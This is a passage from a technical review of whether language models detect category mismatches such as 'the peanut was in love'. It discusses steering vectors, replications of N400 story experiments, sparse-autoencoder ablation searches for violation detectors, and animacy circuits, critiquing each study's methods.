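Distinguishing category mismatch from extreme implausibility requires comparing inconceivable sentences with impossible ones. None of the three new collections contains both classes, so the vector that separates them, which matters most for a type check, has passed tests only on held-out items from the 70 in *Shades of Zero*.

In those items, nearly all the inconceivable sentences end in an abstract noun, while the impossible ones end in a concrete noun. A vector that measured how abstract the last noun is would separate the two groups very well, whether or not the noun suited the verb. Lepori and colleagues report a result that fits this explanation. They computed where 2,000 varied sentences fall along each vector and compared the positions with human ratings of them. Positions on the probable-to-improbable vector correlated best with how likely people thought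 the events were. Positions on the impossible-to-inconceivable vector correlated selectively with how easy a sentence is to picture and how much it brings to mind physical objects or places.

They suggest that people may tell nonsense from impossibility by trying to imagine the event, an idea with a long history in philosophy. That may be true of people, but even sensible sentences about sighs and numbers are harder to picture than sentences about physical objects, so the vector may track abstractness rather than mismatch. One could test this with "She let out a sigh", in which the abstract noun fits its verb. The vector should place that sentence with ordinary ones if it tracks mismatch, or near the cake baked inside a sigh if it tracks abstractness.

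The class has other impurities. "Yesterday" is usually an adverb, so "chilling a drink using yesterday" may sound partly ungrammatical. Among the impossible endings, "a rainbow" arguably violates a restriction itself, because one washes hair with a liquid, as Hu, Sosa and Ullman point out. They also note that some phrases make sense when reinterpreted. A cake made in a freezer might be a tiramisu, and someone might wash hair with applause in a metaphor. The experimenters could ask people to read literally, but a base language model has learned from text full of metaphors and does not follow such instructions.

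The modal vectors affect what a model writes. Lepori and colleagues multiplied them by five and added them to the hidden states of two models while the models completed sentences. Gemma 2 2B normally ended "Someone fixed the car with a" with words such as "screwdriver" or "new engine". With the vector for inconceivable events, its endings included "smile" and "good team". Many other attempts failed, and Llama 3.2 3B, given the same treatment, still wrote about people hitting a ball with a bat. Completions became steadily more surprising as the vector changed from improbable to impossible to inconceivable, but any large enough disturbance can make a model's text more surprising, so a random vector of the same length would have been a useful control.

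### The order in which distinctions appear

Lepori and colleagues also traced when the vectors begin to separate the classes. Even in the smallest models, the earliest layers and the first stages of training, the vectors could separate inconceivable sentences from the other three classes. They next separated probable sentences from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and last improbable from impossible. *Shades of Zero* found much the same pattern in surprisal over the training of an OLMo model. Ungrammatical endings separated first, then impossible phrases from inconceivable ones, and then improbable phrases from impossible ones.

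An early response to nonsense may be compatible with RoBERTa's late response to selectional violations, though the two seem to conflict. The methods differ, and if the vector mainly registers abstract nouns, a lower layer could supply that information before the model has computed how the noun relates to the verb.

If models placed sentences on a single, evenly spaced scale of likelihood, impossible and inconceivable sentences should be about as hard to separate as improbable and impossible ones. Models separate the impossible from the inconceivable much earlier, so either the scale is uneven or they use some further property. GPT-2's surprisals suggest an uneven scale, with an especially large step between impossible and inconceivable phrases. Human judgments favour a further property, because when Lepori and colleagues used the vectors to predict how people sort the phrases into the four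 classes, removing any one of three vectors made the predictions significantly worse.

### A boundary or a continuum?

For those predictions, Lepori and colleagues described each sentence by its positions on three vectors, one for each pair of neighbouring classes. They fitted a statistical model to predict the share of people choosing each answer from these three numbers, and tested it on sentences it hadn't seen. It matched people's answers better than a model based on sentence probability, and better predicted which sentences people would disagree about. Three numbers taken from random directions or from the main axes of variation in ordinary text also did worse than the three vectors, so having three numbers instead of one may explain some of the advantage over probability, but not all of it.

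The next table gives examples from Gemma 2 9B for a simpler task, in which people judged only whether an event was possible.

| Event | People answering "possible" | Predicted from vectors | Predicted from probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| clean a road | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
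| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

Predictions from the vectors follow people's answers closely, while predictions from probability barely change. For staying awake, the predicted share falls gradually, as expected for a quantity with no natural boundary. The predicted share drops sharply between the road and the cloud, but the list has no items between them, so the drop could be a steep part of a continuum.

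The statistical model learned from shares, so it would produce intermediate values even if the hidden states fell into two clean groups with a few uncertain cases. All six events also concern the line between possible and impossible, not the one between impossible and nonsense. People's answers to the freezer and sigh phrases showed that they disagree about the second line too, but a type check would also give mixed results for a noun such as "rainbow" if its category was unclear.

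An experimenter could look for a boundary there by adding intermediate nouns to the cake series, such as a drawer, a puddle, a shadow and a melody, and measuring where each sentence falls on the vector from impossible to inconceivable. Putting the same nouns in a neutral sentence, such as "Someone mentioned a shadow", would show how much of the position comes from the noun itself. If a jump remained after subtracting the noun's contribution, and fell at the same noun for several verbs that need a physical object, it would be much better evidence of a type check than the accuracy of the vectors.

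## Can context make a category mismatch acceptable to a model?

In a story about a peanut that sings and falls in love, "the peanut was in love" is an ordinary sentence. A type check with a fixed entry for each word would still reject it, because peanuts are inanimate. The check would accept it only if the story could change this particular peanut's category to animate. Graded surprisal can explain the same result without categories, because a story about love makes "in love" more probable. If a model accepts the sentence, this is evidence against a fixed check, but it doesn't show whether the peanut's category has changed or only the probabilities of words.

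### How people adapt to a talking yacht

In the best-known experiments on such stories, Nieuwland and Van Berkum (2006, *When Peanuts Fall in Love*) tested whether listeners work out what a sentence means by itself before considering its context. If so, a category mismatch should evoke a larger N400 whatever the story.

The first experiment used EEG recordings from 24 Dutch speakers listening to six-sentence stories about a woman and either a man or an object that behaves like one. In one story, a psychotherapist consoles and advises a sailor or a yacht with emotional problems. The first mention of the yacht evoked a larger N400 than the first mention of the sailor. In the third and fifth sentences, the two responses no longer differed significantly.

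Listeners may not have fully adapted by the third sentence, though. In the stories about objects, the verb just before the noun, "consoled", evoked a slightly larger N400, which suggests that listeners expected the yacht to come next and still found it odd. This effect had also disappeared by the fifth sentence.

The N400 to "yacht" might have shrunk because listeners had heard the word several times. Nieuwland and Van Berkum therefore ran a second experiment, with 42 listeners, in which the critical word was new to the story. In one story, a woman sees a dancing peanut with a big smile, singing about a girl he has just met. Near the end, listeners heard either that the peanut was in love or that it was salted. "Salted" evoked the larger N400, even though it normally suits a peanut better than "in love" does. Almost all the participants said afterwards that they had imagined the objects as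 something like cartoon characters.

This is strong evidence that context can outweigh a selectional restriction in people. But it doesn't show that the mismatch had no effect, because the second experiment didn't compare the peanut in love with a person in love.

### The same stories for language models

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2023), in *When Language Models Fall in Love*, gave these stories to ten left-to-right models, from the smallest GPT-2 to the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA. They first tested ordinary animacy with BLiMP. On pairs of active sentences, such as "Naomi had cleaned a fork" and "That book had cleaned a fork", the models were right over 80 per cent of the time, and some beat the human score of about 87 per cent. On passive pairs they scored about 80 per cent, compared with 86 for people. Hanna and colleagues point out that a model could do this well just by associating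 each noun with the verbs it usually goes with.

The stories test whether a model can depart from those associations. Hanna and colleagues translated them into English and measured output surprisal where the original experiments had measured the N400. At the first mention, the object had a much higher surprisal than the person in every model. By the third mention, both values had fallen steeply and were close together, but the difference was still significant in all but the largest models. By the fifth mention, it had disappeared in more of the large models. When Hanna and colleagues gave the original Dutch stories to four Dutch models, the difference was still significant at the fifth mention in all four.

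They conclude that models adapt less well than people. The comparison is a little unfair, because a model's surprisal contains no measurement noise, while brain recordings contain a lot. A difference of the same relative size could be significant in a model and undetectable in 24 listeners. The listeners' response to "consoled" also suggests that people had not fully adapted by that point.

Repetition is a more serious problem with models than with people because transformers have attention mechanisms, called induction heads, that copy earlier parts of a text. Copying would make "yacht" less surprising at each mention even if the model still treated the yacht as an ordinary boat.

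The stories from the second experiment avoid this problem. In one, a girl sits next to a diamond who tells her that he likes to eat erasers and sing songs, and the diamond is then described as either "foolish" or "valuable". On average, every model gave the adjective that suits a person a lower surprisal than the one that suits the object. Large models did so in over 90 per cent of the stories. When the models read only "The diamond was quite", without a story, the order was reversed. So whatever animacy information these models use in their predictions, it doesn't make "foolish" improbable for diamonds regardless of context.

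A third set of stories, from an English experiment by Boudewyn and colleagues (2019), adds a comparison with a person. In one story, a peanut who has won a jackpot first has a big smile on his face and is then amazed at his luck. In the control version, the peanut is replaced by a fellow. Hanna and colleagues measured surprisal at "smile" and at "amazed". Because these are different words, a drop in surprisal from one to the other would mean little by itself, but the difference between the peanut and fellow versions can be compared across the two words. That difference was smaller at "amazed", especially in the larger models, but it remained significant in all ten. After one sentence of adaptation, the models still assigned "amazed" a lower probability for the peanut than for the fellow.

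### One clue instead of a story

A long story contains many words about people, any of which could make "foolish" more probable. Hanna and colleagues therefore reduced the context to a single verb, in sentences such as "The chair spoke and began to". They built 10,000 such sentences from 181 nouns for concrete objects and 191 verbs that require an animate subject. For each sentence, they compared the model's next-word predictions with those after two reference sentences, "The chair began to" and a sentence about a person, such as "The woman began to".

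They measured the difference between two sets of predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If A is the distribution of next words after the sentence about a person and O is the distribution after the sentence about the speaking chair, the divergence is

D(A‖O) = Σ A(w) × log [A(w) / O(w)]

where the sum runs over all possible next words w. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

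Suppose that only two continuations are possible, "laugh" and "creak", with these invented probabilities:

| Sentence so far | laugh | creak |
|---|---|---|
| The woman began to | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The chair began to | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| The chair spoke and began to | 0.6 | 0.4 |

With logarithms to base 2, the divergence between the model's predictions for the woman and for the speaking chair is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.4), or about 0.33 bits. The same calculation for the ordinary chair and the speaking chair gives about 0.79 bits, so the predictions for the speaking chair are closer to those for the woman than to those for the ordinary chair.

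In all ten models, adding the verb moved the predictions towards those for a person. In the three OPT models from Meta that Hanna and colleagues tested, the predictions ended up closer to those for a person than to those for an ordinary object. The LLaMA models showed the same pattern only weakly. Results also varied greatly between sentences. After "The kilt commented and started to", the likeliest words included "walk" and "laugh". But after "The telephone sighed and began to", the likeliest word was "ring", and the predicted descriptions of a dime that had retired included "rare" and "valuable".

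Verbs for mental or social activities, such as "think" and "marry", shifted the predictions somewhat more than verbs for physical ones, such as "walk". Hanna and colleagues suggest that this is because objects often "dance" metaphorically but seldom "marry". It made no clear difference how animate people consider an object to be.

The model's predictions might also depend only on "spoke and began to", which usually follows a person, and not on the chair. To make this less likely, Hanna and colleagues moved the verb before the noun, as in "After it spoke, the chair began to". The predictions still shifted towards those for a person, but no model's predictions ended up closer to those for a person than to those for an ordinary chair. The pronoun "it", which suggests an object, may have contributed to this.

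Even the reordered sentence contains "spoke", so it doesn't fully separate the effect of the chair's category from the verb's effect. A better control would be "After the man spoke, the chair began to", where someone else does the speaking. If the model records the chair as animate because the chair spoke, the man's speech should have little effect on what it predicts the chair will do. If "spoke" just makes human activities more probable, "laugh" should still be a likely continuation.

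### A changed category or related words?

In *Can Peanuts Fall in Love with Distributional Semantics?*, Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen (2023) tested how far related words alone could explain the peanut story's effect. They used the original Dutch stories and six Dutch language models. In all six models, the story removed the usual advantage of words like "salted" over words like "in love". In the two versions of GPT-2, it significantly reversed that advantage, as it had in people.

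They then tried a method that uses no information about sentence structure, including word order and who did what. It gives each word a fixed vector based on the words that tend to appear near it in text. To score a word, it averages the vectors of all the preceding words and measures the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors, from that average to the word's own vector.

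Suppose each vector has two numbers, one for romance and one for food. "In love" is (1, 0), while "salted" and "peanut" are both (0, 1). If "peanut" is the only word in the context, the distance to "salted" is 0 and the distance to "in love" is 1. Adding four words from the story, such as "singing" and "smile", each with the vector (1, 0), changes the context's average to (0.8, 0.2). The distance to "in love" then falls to 0.03, and the distance to "salted" rises to 0.76.

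Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen found much the same with three sets of real word vectors. In all three, the story changed the comparison in the expected direction, and in two it significantly reversed the order. Averaging word vectors is therefore enough to produce a reversal, so a reversal in a language model is not by itself evidence of revised categories.

Van Berkum (2008) argues that a story affects people's N400 mainly through how well a word fits what the speaker is talking about at that moment, and that the effect can't be reduced to associations between words. Language models could also use context this way, but related words can mislead them. In the 2025 study by Michaelov and colleagues, models could assign a higher probability to a brake than to an explorer giving a car a parking ticket. *When Context Misleads* (2026) reports a similar effect in texts containing "again", which presupposes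 that something has happened before. In incoherent texts, surprisal was lower when a distracting part of the context contained a matching word, even though this didn't make the text coherent.

Telling the explanations apart requires a story that uses the same words but in which the peanut is only a snack. The table shows the ending each explanation predicts for "The peanut was …".

| Story | Fixed category | Revised category | Related words |
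|---|---|---|---|
| None | salted | salted | salted |
| A peanut sings about the girl he loves | salted | in love | in love |
| A woman eats a peanut and sings about the man she loves | salted | salted | in love |

If a model gives "salted" the higher probability after the third story, related words can't be the whole explanation, because the model must have tracked who is in love. But it might still not have reclassified the peanut as animate. It could have learned that whoever sings about a sweetheart is probably in love, and applied this to the peanut without treating it as animate in any other respect.

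If context changes the peanut's category, the effects should extend beyond what the story describes. After the peanut has sung about a girl, the model should also give a higher probability to its being ticklish, left-handed or afraid of heights, which the story doesn't mention. An experimenter could measure this increase for many such descriptions and compare the results with a version in which the singer is a man. Class preference also predicts an increase, so the experimenter would have to consider its size. If the model treated the peanut as fully animate, the remaining difference in probability between peanut and man should be about the same for every description that needs an animate subject. The closest result so far is the kilt that commented and then started to walk or laugh, but such continuations are common after any human subject that comments.

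The hidden states might give a clearer answer than the predictions, because a model that assigns "in love" a low surprisal could still register the mismatch after processing those words. One could test this by taking the vectors that Lepori and colleagues used to separate nonsense from merely impossible events and applying them at the end of "The peanut was in love", with and without the story. If the story lowered the surprisal but didn't change the sentence's position along the vectors, the model would be predicting the words while still registering that they don't suit a peanut. If the position also changed, it would be much harder to argue that the model has a fixed check for such mismatches.

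In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) traced which parts of four models lead those models to predict a person or a thing. They warn that personified objects and whole stories may depend on other parts, so experiments on ordinary animacy can't settle whether context can make a category mismatch acceptable.

### Asking newer models directly

Commercial chatbots don't always provide word probabilities, so Ranaldi, Pucci and Zanzotto asked seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, to rate how surprising a story was from 0 to 30 (*Animate, or Inanimate, That is the Question for Large Language Models*, 2024). In the stories that repeat the object, the ratings followed the human pattern. The models at first rated the object as more surprising than the person, but the difference shrank as the story went on. It disappeared only in the largest models.

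Their results for the peanut stories are harder to interpret. Without a story, the adjectives that suit a person got higher ratings than those that suit the object, as expected. But Ranaldi and colleagues write that the story lowered the ratings more for the adjectives that suit the object. They describe this as in line with the human experiments, but taken literally, it is the opposite of what happens in people. They may have confused the adjectives with the objects.

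A rating also differs from surprisal. The model generates the rating as text in answer to a question, and it can rate a talking apple pie as surprising without having assigned the words a low probability. The ratings may also reflect what the models learned about such experiments in training, since the 2006 study was published long before they were trained.

Olsen and Padó (2026), in *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, asked two small models, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, to write a context for each of a set of anomalous sentences in which it would make sense. They took 40 sentences from each of five collections, including BLiMP's animacy violations. Crowd workers then rated each sentence from 1 (nonsensical) to 7 (makes sense), first alone and then with the context. The average rating rose from about 3.9 to 5.3 with Phi's contexts and to 5.4 with Llama's.

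One of the few sentences that resisted both models was "Every eggplant wasn't dropping by every mall", which resembles the animacy violations in BLiMP. BLiMP sentences received the lowest rating more often than sentences from any other collection, both alone and in context. This fits the idea that a violated restriction is harder to repair than an odd fact, but many BLiMP sentences are also strange in other ways.

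The ratings call for some caution because agreement between workers was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.16. The workers also saw the context immediately after rating the sentence alone, so they could easily have guessed that it was meant to raise their ratings. Still, an average rise of about 1.5 points is too large to come from random disagreement.

When Olsen and Padó asked the two models to rate the same sentences, the models' ratings also rose with context. Without a context, the models rated the sentences lower than people did, even though the same models could write a context that made most of the sentences acceptable. Olsen and Padó suggest that people may imagine a suitable context when they rate a sentence on its own, and that the models do this less often.

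Some of the generated contexts don't change any categories. For "The thunderstorm runs the portrait", Phi generated a fantasy in which storms can bring objects to life, which changes what kind of thing a storm is. Llama described lightning that made the objects in a portrait appear to run, so the storm remains an ordinary storm and only the verb is reinterpreted. When a model accepts a mismatch, it may therefore have reinterpreted the sentence without changing any category.

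### Coercion and metaphor

In "Maria began the book", the verb normally takes an activity, but a book is an object. A listener supplies the missing activity, usually reading or writing. What the listener knows about books limits the options, and what they know about Maria helps them choose, so writing becomes more likely if she is a novelist. The listener still understands the book as an object but adds an event that no word in the sentence names. Linguists call this complement coercion.

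The peanut in love is improbable unless a story has made it probable, but "began the book" is common in ordinary text, so a model can give it low surprisal without any context. This makes coercion useful for testing whether a mismatch triggers a separate step, which here would add the missing event, such as reading.

A model could register no mismatch and still prefer "reading" to "boiling" when asked what Maria began to do with the book, because books and reading go together in text whatever the verb. A better test would compare "Maria began the book" with "Maria began the meeting", which needs no repair because a meeting is already an event. The experimenter would match the sentences so that "book" and "meeting" are equally probable, then check whether the hidden states at "book" move towards those for "reading the book". A similar shift in "Maria bought the book" would reflect only the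 usual association between books and reading.

Other mismatches disappear when a noun is taken to refer to something else. Olsen and Padó mention "The building bounced through the party", which makes sense if the building is a guest at a costume party. One participant in Nieuwland and Van Berkum's experiments reported consistently understanding the stories about objects this way, as a transfer of reference. For that listener, "peanut" would have referred to something that could fall in love, so the peanut itself didn't have to be animate. Low surprisal for "in love" is consistent with both this reading and the cartoon that most participants imagined.

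In a metaphor, the predicate often changes meaning. Prices can climb because "climb" has an extended sense that covers any increase. Since this use is common, a model can learn it like any other sense of the word, without detecting a clash and repairing it. If a model gave metaphors a higher probability than nonsense but a lower one than literal sentences, graded surprisal would explain the ranking. A harder test would use new metaphors that are exactly as improbable as the nonsense. If hidden states still separated the two, the model would have registered that the metaphors can be interpreted.

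That comparison requires nonsense that people can't interpret, which is hard to find. *Making Sense of Nonsense* found that people consistently judge some inconceivable events to be more likely than others, and examined whether this depends on how easily they can find a metaphorical reading. Its examples include the number 13 writing a play and a girl being a prime number. One collection that Olsen and Padó used consists of metaphors that other researchers had deliberately turned into nonsense, such as "The date was a bus". A generated context raised the ratings of these sentences by 1.7 points on average, almost as much as for the other collections. Olsen and Padó's own example of pure nonsense is "settling dog transparent", but a model could tell this phrase from a metaphor by its grammar alone.

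## Do models contain components that detect violations?

Probes and difference vectors can show that a model's hidden states distinguish "the plane laughed" from "the plane landed", but not whether the model uses the distinction. To test that, a researcher has to find the part of the model that registers the mismatch, remove it, and check whether only the model's handling of mismatches changes.

### Sparse autoencoders and ablation

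The individual numbers in a hidden state are poor candidates for violation detectors, because a single number often responds to many unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a model represents far more properties than a hidden state has numbers, giving each property its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. Researchers call these directions features and try to recover them with a network called a sparse autoencoder.

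Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The first half of the network, the encoder, computes how active each feature i is in a hidden state x:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the hidden state by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its activity, plus a constant:

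x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

If every direction has length 1, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt hidden state, and the second penalises activity, so most features are inactive most of the time. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, and the features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The hidden state (1.2, 1.6) is 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, which gives an activity penalty of 2.8λ. It is also twice the third direction, which gives a penalty of only 2λ, so training favours using the third feature alone.

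The largest of the three autoencoders had about 34 million features. In each autoencoder, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and these features together explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the hidden states. The features may therefore leave up to 35 per cent of the variance unexplained.

The autoencoder learns its features without labels, so a researcher has to work out what each one responds to from the texts that activate it. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats the features as a set of linear probes whose labels are unknown, and cautions that the set may not be exhaustive.

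Ablation then tests what the feature does. Suppose the hidden state is (2.2, 1.6), which the autoencoder represents as 2 units of the third feature and 1 unit of the first. To remove the first feature, the researcher sets its activity to zero, decodes the result to get (1.2, 1.6), and runs the remaining layers from there. The removal causes any change in the output. Because removing almost anything can disturb a model, the researcher also removes the same number of randomly chosen features for comparison.

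### A search in six models

In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Sebastian Padó used this method to look for features that become active at a violation and lower the sentence's probability. They describe this as a search for where a model computes g, the variable that marks a wording as correct or faulty in Hu and colleagues' theory. They tested GPT-2 small, three Gemma 3 models and two Qwen3.5 models, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, on 13 phenomena from BLiMP. For each model, they used existing autoencoders at four layers, between 25 and 85 per cent of the way through the model.

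To find candidates, they gave each feature j a sensitivity score, its average activity in the bad sentences minus its average activity in the good ones:

Φⱼ = (1 / NT) Σ Σ (activity in bad sentence − activity in good sentence)

The sums run over all N pairs and all T token positions. Hardy and Padó took the features with the highest scores as candidates and report results for the top 15 in GPT-2.

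The score depends on the size of the difference, not on how consistent it is. Suppose one feature has an activity of 1 in every bad sentence and 0 in every good one, while another averages 30 in bad sentences and 28 in good ones. The first is a perfect detector, but the second has twice its score. The second probably has some general function and is just slightly more active in the bad sentences.

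Hardy and Padó required a genuine set of detectors to meet three criteria at the same layer:

- Removing the features makes bad sentences more probable, and does so more than removing random features.
- Removing them changes the log-probability of good sentences by less than 0.05 on average, with no significant difference from removing random features.
- Removing them favours bad sentences over good ones, again more than removing random features.

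The table shows how many of the 13 phenomena met each criterion in at least one layer, counting only results that also passed the statistical tests.

| Criterion | GPT-2 | Gemma 3 270M | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 2B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad sentences more probable | 9 | 13 | 13 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Good sentences unchanged | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Bad favoured over good | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
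| First two together | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| All three together | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only one phenomenon in one model met all three criteria, and no feature was consistently shared across all the phenomena. Hardy and Padó conclude that the models contain information relevant to violations, but that it can't be cleanly separated from general information about the sentence. Their breakdown of the GPT-2 results is supposed to show each phenomenon at the layer where it meets the most criteria, but none of them meets all three there, so the breakdown doesn't identify the one that succeeded.

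### The results for selectional restrictions

BLiMP's animacy violations, such as "Amanda was respected by some picture", appear in the breakdown under the label S-selection. These are the average changes in log-probability at layer 10 of GPT-2's 12 layers, followed by the number used for the third criterion:

| | 15 candidates removed | 15 random features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Change for bad sentences | +0.4257 | +0.0005 |
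| Change for good sentences | +0.2156 | +0.0058 |
| Third margin, as printed | +0.9772 | +0.7618 |

If these are natural logarithms, removing the candidate features makes a typical bad sentence about 1.5 times as probable, while removing random features barely changes its probability. This meets the first criterion but not the second, because good sentences also become about 1.24 times as probable. Their log-probability changes by 0.2156, more than four times the permitted 0.05.

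The third criterion passes too, but its number is misleading. Hardy and Padó describe it in words as the difference between the changes for bad and good sentences. That difference is 0.4257 − 0.2156 = 0.2101. But the formula they print compares the two log-probabilities after the removal and never subtracts what they were before:

third margin = log P(bad, after removal) − log P(good, after removal)

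The numbers in the table follow this formula. For the candidates, the printed margin exceeds the difference between the changes by 0.7671. For random features, the difference is 0.0005 − 0.0058 = −0.0053, and the printed margin of 0.7618 exceeds it by the same amount. This amount must be the gap between the bad and the good sentences before any features were removed, so GPT-2 already gave the sentences with animacy violations a higher probability, on average, than the correct ones. That is possible even if it ranks most pairs correctly. The choice of nouns may be responsible, since a phrase like "that book" can easily be more predictable than a name like "Naomi".

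The S-selection result holds after the correction, because 0.2101 is still positive and well above the random value, but other results change. The fourth column of this table gives the difference the criterion was meant to measure.

| Phenomenon in GPT-2 | Change, bad | Change, good | Difference | Printed margin | Third criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-selection | +0.43 | +0.22 | +0.21 | +0.98 | passed |
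| Gaps left by question words | +0.59 | +0.20 | +0.39 | +0.31 | passed |
| Determiner-noun agreement | +0.19 | +0.05 | +0.14 | −0.52 | failed |
| Ellipsis | +0.38 | +0.29 | +0.08 | −3.36 | failed |
| Island effects | −0.80 | −0.73 | −0.06 | +0.004 | passed |

The formula as printed makes it hard for a phenomenon to pass when the model knows the rule well, because the good sentences start far ahead of the bad ones. Determiner-noun agreement fails for this reason. Island effects, which are limits on where a question word can move from, pass even though the removal hurt the bad sentences more than the good ones. The intended difference is positive for 12 of the 13 phenomena, although some of these differences are too small to mean much.

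Correcting the formula could therefore raise the number of full successes, but not by much. A phenomenon must still meet the first two criteria, which happened in only 7 of 78 cases across the six models.

The second criterion is too strict in places. For irregular verb forms in GPT-2, removing the candidates changed the good sentences by 0.016, less than the 0.029 from removing random features. The phenomenon still fails because the test counts a significant difference in either direction. S-selection would fail even a one-directional test, because removing its candidates changed the good sentences far more than removing random features did.

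### Why the search may have failed

Hardy and Padó suggest three explanations for the negative result. Their score may have missed the right features, as the two features above show it could. Feature absorption may also have kept the autoencoders from isolating such features. In absorption, a general feature stays inactive wherever a more specific one already covers the case. For example, a feature for violations in general might stay inactive at agreement errors because a separate feature for wrong verb endings carries the same information. Finally, the relevant features may be spread over several layers, so removing them from one layer leaves those in other layers intact. The number of features removed together isn't the main problem, because removing only the highest-scoring feature still mostly affected the good sentences.

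Some of BLiMP's good sentences are strange themselves, which may be part of the difficulty. A feature that registered strange text would be active in both sentences of such a pair, and removing it would make both more probable. The feature would then fail the second criterion even if it never responded to normal English. Repeating the test with natural good sentences would show whether this happened.

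A feature that becomes active only when the model reads the clashing word can't be what made that word improbable. In "Amanda was respected by some picture", only the full stop follows the clash, so removing a true detector could change only the probability of that full stop. Any other effect on the sentence must come from features active earlier, where it is still identical to its correct partner, and those features help to predict the noun. A detector could affect more words in an active-voice sentence such as "That book had cleaned a fork", because "a fork" follows the clash. Measuring the change in probability at each word, instead of adding it up over the sentence, would separate the effect of detecting the clash from the effect of predicting the clashing word.

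For S-selection, the result is therefore weak evidence for or against a detector. A difference of 0.21 between bad and good sentences could easily come from features that predict which nouns suit which verbs.

### Ten neurons and shared units

Wang and colleagues, whose probe detected grammatical errors better than sentence probability did, seem at first to have found something much more compact. They joined the hidden states from all layers at the last token and trained a probe on them with LASSO, a penalty on the total size of the probe's weights that pushes most of them to exactly zero. They strengthened the penalty until only a chosen share of the numbers in the hidden states, which they call neurons, still had nonzero weights, then trained an ordinary probe on those neurons alone.

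The probe still worked well on BLiMP with 0.01 per cent of the neurons, or about ten. The exact number is 4 for Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers of 2,048 neurons, and 16 for Gemma 2 9B.

Wang and colleagues also trained probes on 30 random sets of neurons of the same size, and these did fairly well too. The selected neurons had a clear advantage, which grew as the sets got smaller, but the signal is evidently not confined to them, since random sets picked up some of it. The selected neurons also come from many layers, with a concentration in the last one. The experiment only reads from the neurons and doesn't remove them, so it can't show that the model uses them. If a signal has copies all over the model, a probe can detect it from ten neurons even if removing those ten would change very little. The finding is therefore compatible with the failed search for detectors.

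For each BLiMP contrast, Kryvosheieva and colleagues used half of the sentence pairs to select the 1 per cent of units that best separated bad from good sentences. They then set those units to zero and tested the model on the other half. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. Across the seven models, the drop ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek's 7B model to 20.9 in Gemma 3 4B.

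The selection itself was reliable. Two selections, each made from a separate half of the pairs, shared between 63 and 95 per cent of their units, depending on the contrast. The overlap was only 1 per cent when correct sentences were arbitrarily divided into "good" and "bad" ones.

So some units matter for particular rules, at least in some models. It is less clear whether they detect errors, because removing units that only help to predict the right verb form would also reduce accuracy. As a further control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs in the correct sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but kept the grammar, and selected the units that responded to the change. Of these units, 13.3 per cent were also agreement units. Different types of agreement share slightly more units with each other than that, so the researchers conclude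 that the agreement units mainly capture syntax.

Agreement errors share only about half as many units with other grammatical errors as they do with swapped words. That would be surprising if the agreement units were part of a detector for bad grammar. They may partly respond to any word that doesn't suit its context, or to whatever changes when one word replaces another.

A general error detector should also work across languages. In Gemma, about 10 per cent of the units for agreement in Russian were also units for agreement in English, and for Chinese the overlap was about 2 per cent. Wang and colleagues' English-trained probes worked in Russian and Chinese, so models may have a shared signal that isn't concentrated in the most responsive units.

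### How a model supplies a category

For selectional restrictions, researchers have had more success finding a different mechanism, the one that leads a model to expect a person or a thing. Punzo and colleagues built pairs of unfinished passive sentences such as "The victim was examined by the" and "The victim was blinded by the". The first calls for a person and the second for a physical cause. They used one language model to generate the vocabulary and another to filter out implausible beginnings, which left 16,305 pairs. In 9,532 of these, every noun and verb was a single token in all four models tested.

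The measure m was the average score a model gave to about 400 to 450 nouns for people, minus the average for a similar number of nouns for things, events and substances. A model succeeded on a pair if m was positive for the first beginning and negative for the second. The four models, GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, succeeded on 45 to 50 per cent of the pairs, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

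Punzo and colleagues then looked for a circuit, a set of components and connections that produces this behaviour. The components are the attention heads, which are the separate units that carry out attention within a layer, and the calculations that follow attention, called MLPs. For each connection, they estimated how much the measure would change if the connection carried the value it has for the other sentence:

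score = (z′ − z) · ḡ

Here z and z′ are the values sent along the connection for the two sentences. The vector ḡ is the sensitivity of the measure to that value, averaged over several steps between the sentences. They ranked the connections by the size of this score and tested how many were needed. To do so, they ran the model on the sentence that calls for a thing, but gave the chosen connections their values from the sentence that calls for a person. Faithfulness is the share of the difference that this restores:

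faithfulness = (m_patched − m_thing) / (m_person − m_thing)

For example, if the measure is 1.5 for the person sentence, −0.5 for the thing sentence and 1.2 after the replacement, faithfulness is 1.7/2 = 0.85. Punzo and colleagues took the smallest set of connections that reached this level. It contained 1.74 per cent of the connections in Qwen and 7 to 13 per cent of those in the other models, more than researchers have found for tasks such as naming a country's capital.

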